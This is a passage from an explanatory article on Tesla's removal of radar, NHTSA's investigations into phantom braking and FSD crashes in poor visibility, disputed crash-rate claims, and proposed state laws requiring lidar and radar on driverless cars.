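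When NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, the investigation covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, not counting duplicates. Typically, a car on a fast road slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds although its lane was clear. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions, but its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that some of Tesla's complaint and field data corresponded with the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

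The timing doesn't prove that removing radar caused the braking. Publicity affected the number of complaints, Tesla's software was changing along with the sensors, and some of the 2021 cars left the factory with radar. The shadows are suggestive, though, because a shadow can look like an obstacle in a camera image but produces no radar echo.

In February and March 2022, Tesla released software updates aimed at reducing needless braking. Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla evidently reduced the problem without bringing back radar.

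Reducing false alarms usually makes a system miss more objects, but the complaints don't show whether that happened in these cars. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla to list the changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and to describe any effect on missed detections.

Some Tesla engineers warned that raindrops or bright sun could blind the cameras and lead to accidents, but Musk overruled them, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. Former employees, test drivers and safety officials told the newspaper that crashes and near misses increased after Tesla removed radar. Their accounts deserve some weight, but without mileage figures we can't tell how much the risk rose.

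### The investigation into crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA is examining whether Teslas can recognise when their cameras are impaired. Its investigation, EA26002, covers about 3.2 million vehicles equipped with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and its earlier beta version. Despite the name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, including one that killed someone and another that caused an injury, and it planned to analyse six more incidents, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

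When Tesla stopped using radar, it introduced software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until just before the crash. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those crashes, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

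Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were more crashes than Tesla reported, because gaps in the company's data made them hard to identify consistently.

Tesla says it has since solved the problem of glare. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the loss of camera performance, according to the report that closed the preliminary stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The name suggests the network works from the camera chip's raw readings. If so, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing throws away, but not light that dust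 or fog keeps from reaching the chip.

Radar would probably have helped in some of these crashes, since glare and dust hardly affect it, but NHTSA hasn't established this. Its investigation is about the warnings, not the lack of radar, and a car with radar could also fail to warn its driver.

Still, a second kind of sensor makes it easier to notice when the first is impaired. Camera-only software must judge the quality of its images from the images themselves, and when dust hides a car, the road may simply look empty. If a radar had still detected the car ahead, the sensor disagreement that worries Musk could have warned these drivers.

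NHTSA has also requested the tests and internal messages behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company submitted during the preliminary stage. The agency considers the document, whose contents aren't public, particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras. It also wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

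Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for full answers to eight of the questions, including the one about the radar document. NHTSA doesn't appear to have ordered a recall or closed the case since. The agency can seek a recall only after an investigation reaches this stage, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

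EA26002 doesn't cover the software that drives Tesla's robotaxis without supervision, and that software may behave differently. But a Cybercab has no driver to warn, so if glare impairs its cameras, the car itself has to detect the problem, slow down and find a safe place to stop.

### What crash rates can show

We can't tell whether nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is many or few without knowing how far the cars drove with FSD in glare, fog and dust, and how often human drivers crash in the same conditions.

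Both companies say that their systems are much safer than human drivers. Waymo's latest figure is 95% fewer serious crashes. Tesla's finance chief has called a car using FSD ten times safer than a human-driven one, and Musk has shown a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged those statements in a letter to NHTSA in June 2026, which drew on a Reuters investigation. The letter, from Senator Markey's office (2026), lists four problems:

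- Tesla counted only its own crashes in which an airbag went off, but compared them with national figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed. If a third of towed vehicles had an airbag go off, two equally safe fleets would appear to differ threefold.
- It compared its cars with all vehicles on American roads, which are much older on average and lack many modern safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD eight seconds before a crash, Tesla's figures leave it out.
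- It relied on data that cars send automatically, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it.

The letter shows that Tesla's figures are unreliable, but not that FSD is more dangerous than human driving. The figures also describe supervised cars, in which a human prevents some of the crashes the software would have caused, so they aren't comparable to Waymo's figures for driverless cars.

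Official data on Tesla's robotaxis don't allow the comparison either. NHTSA collects crash reports but doesn't require companies to say how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so the reports can't be used to calculate a crash rate. In October 2026 the agency began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles, speed in school zones. The petition lists no crashes, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), but it concerns speeding and gives no mileage, so it doesn't provide a crash rate either.

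Even accurate crash rates for both fleets wouldn't isolate the effect of the sensors, because the fleets also differ in maps, software, remote help, cities and how cautiously they drive. Suppose one fleet has 1 crash per million miles in clear weather and 2 in fog, while another has 1.1 in clear weather and 10 in fog. If the first does a fifth of its driving in fog and the second does none, their overall rates are 1.2 and 1.1, so the second looks safer even though it has a higher crash rate in both kinds of weather.

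Tesla may have the data for a better comparison. In the spring of 2021 it was building nearly identical cars with and without radar, and it later turned off the radar in cars already on the road. Comparing their crashes and near misses in the same weather would come close to an experiment, if analysts could account for the software changes made at the same time. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests in poor visibility from before and after it stopped using radar.

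### Laws that would require more sensors

Some legislators don't want to wait for such evidence. A New Jersey bill, S1677, sponsored by Andrew Zwicker, a state senator and physicist, would require fully driverless cars to have cameras and two other kinds of sensing system, in practice lidar and radar. Popa (2026) reports in *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar* that Tesla's robotaxis couldn't operate there without new hardware. The Senate's transportation committee adopted the current version on 11 May 2026, and the bill was still going through the legislature in July. It would be the first state law of its kind. A nearly identical bill was pending in New York.

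The main advantage of such a rule is that it is easy to enforce. An inspector can check whether a car has a lidar, but can't easily check a company's claim about how rarely its cameras miss a pedestrian in fog. The rule would also give every driverless car at least the physical means to detect some objects that cameras can't.

A rule requiring all three kinds of sensor wouldn't guarantee redundancy. A car could feed all three into one network that, like ordinary BEVFusion, stops detecting objects when the lidar fails. The rule would allow that car but ban a camera-only car that reliably slowed down in fog. It could also keep out better camera systems developed later.

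A performance rule could instead require a car to detect a pedestrian from far enough away to stop, in stated levels of fog and glare, and to slow down whenever it can't. The UN regulation for automated lane keeping already includes some requirements like this. Tesla could meet such a rule with cameras alone if they are as good as the company says. Regulators would need realistic tests, which are harder to design than a list of required sensors.

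Neither New Jersey's bill nor a performance rule limited to driverless cars would affect the 3.2 million vehicles in EA26002, because their human drivers are legally in charge.
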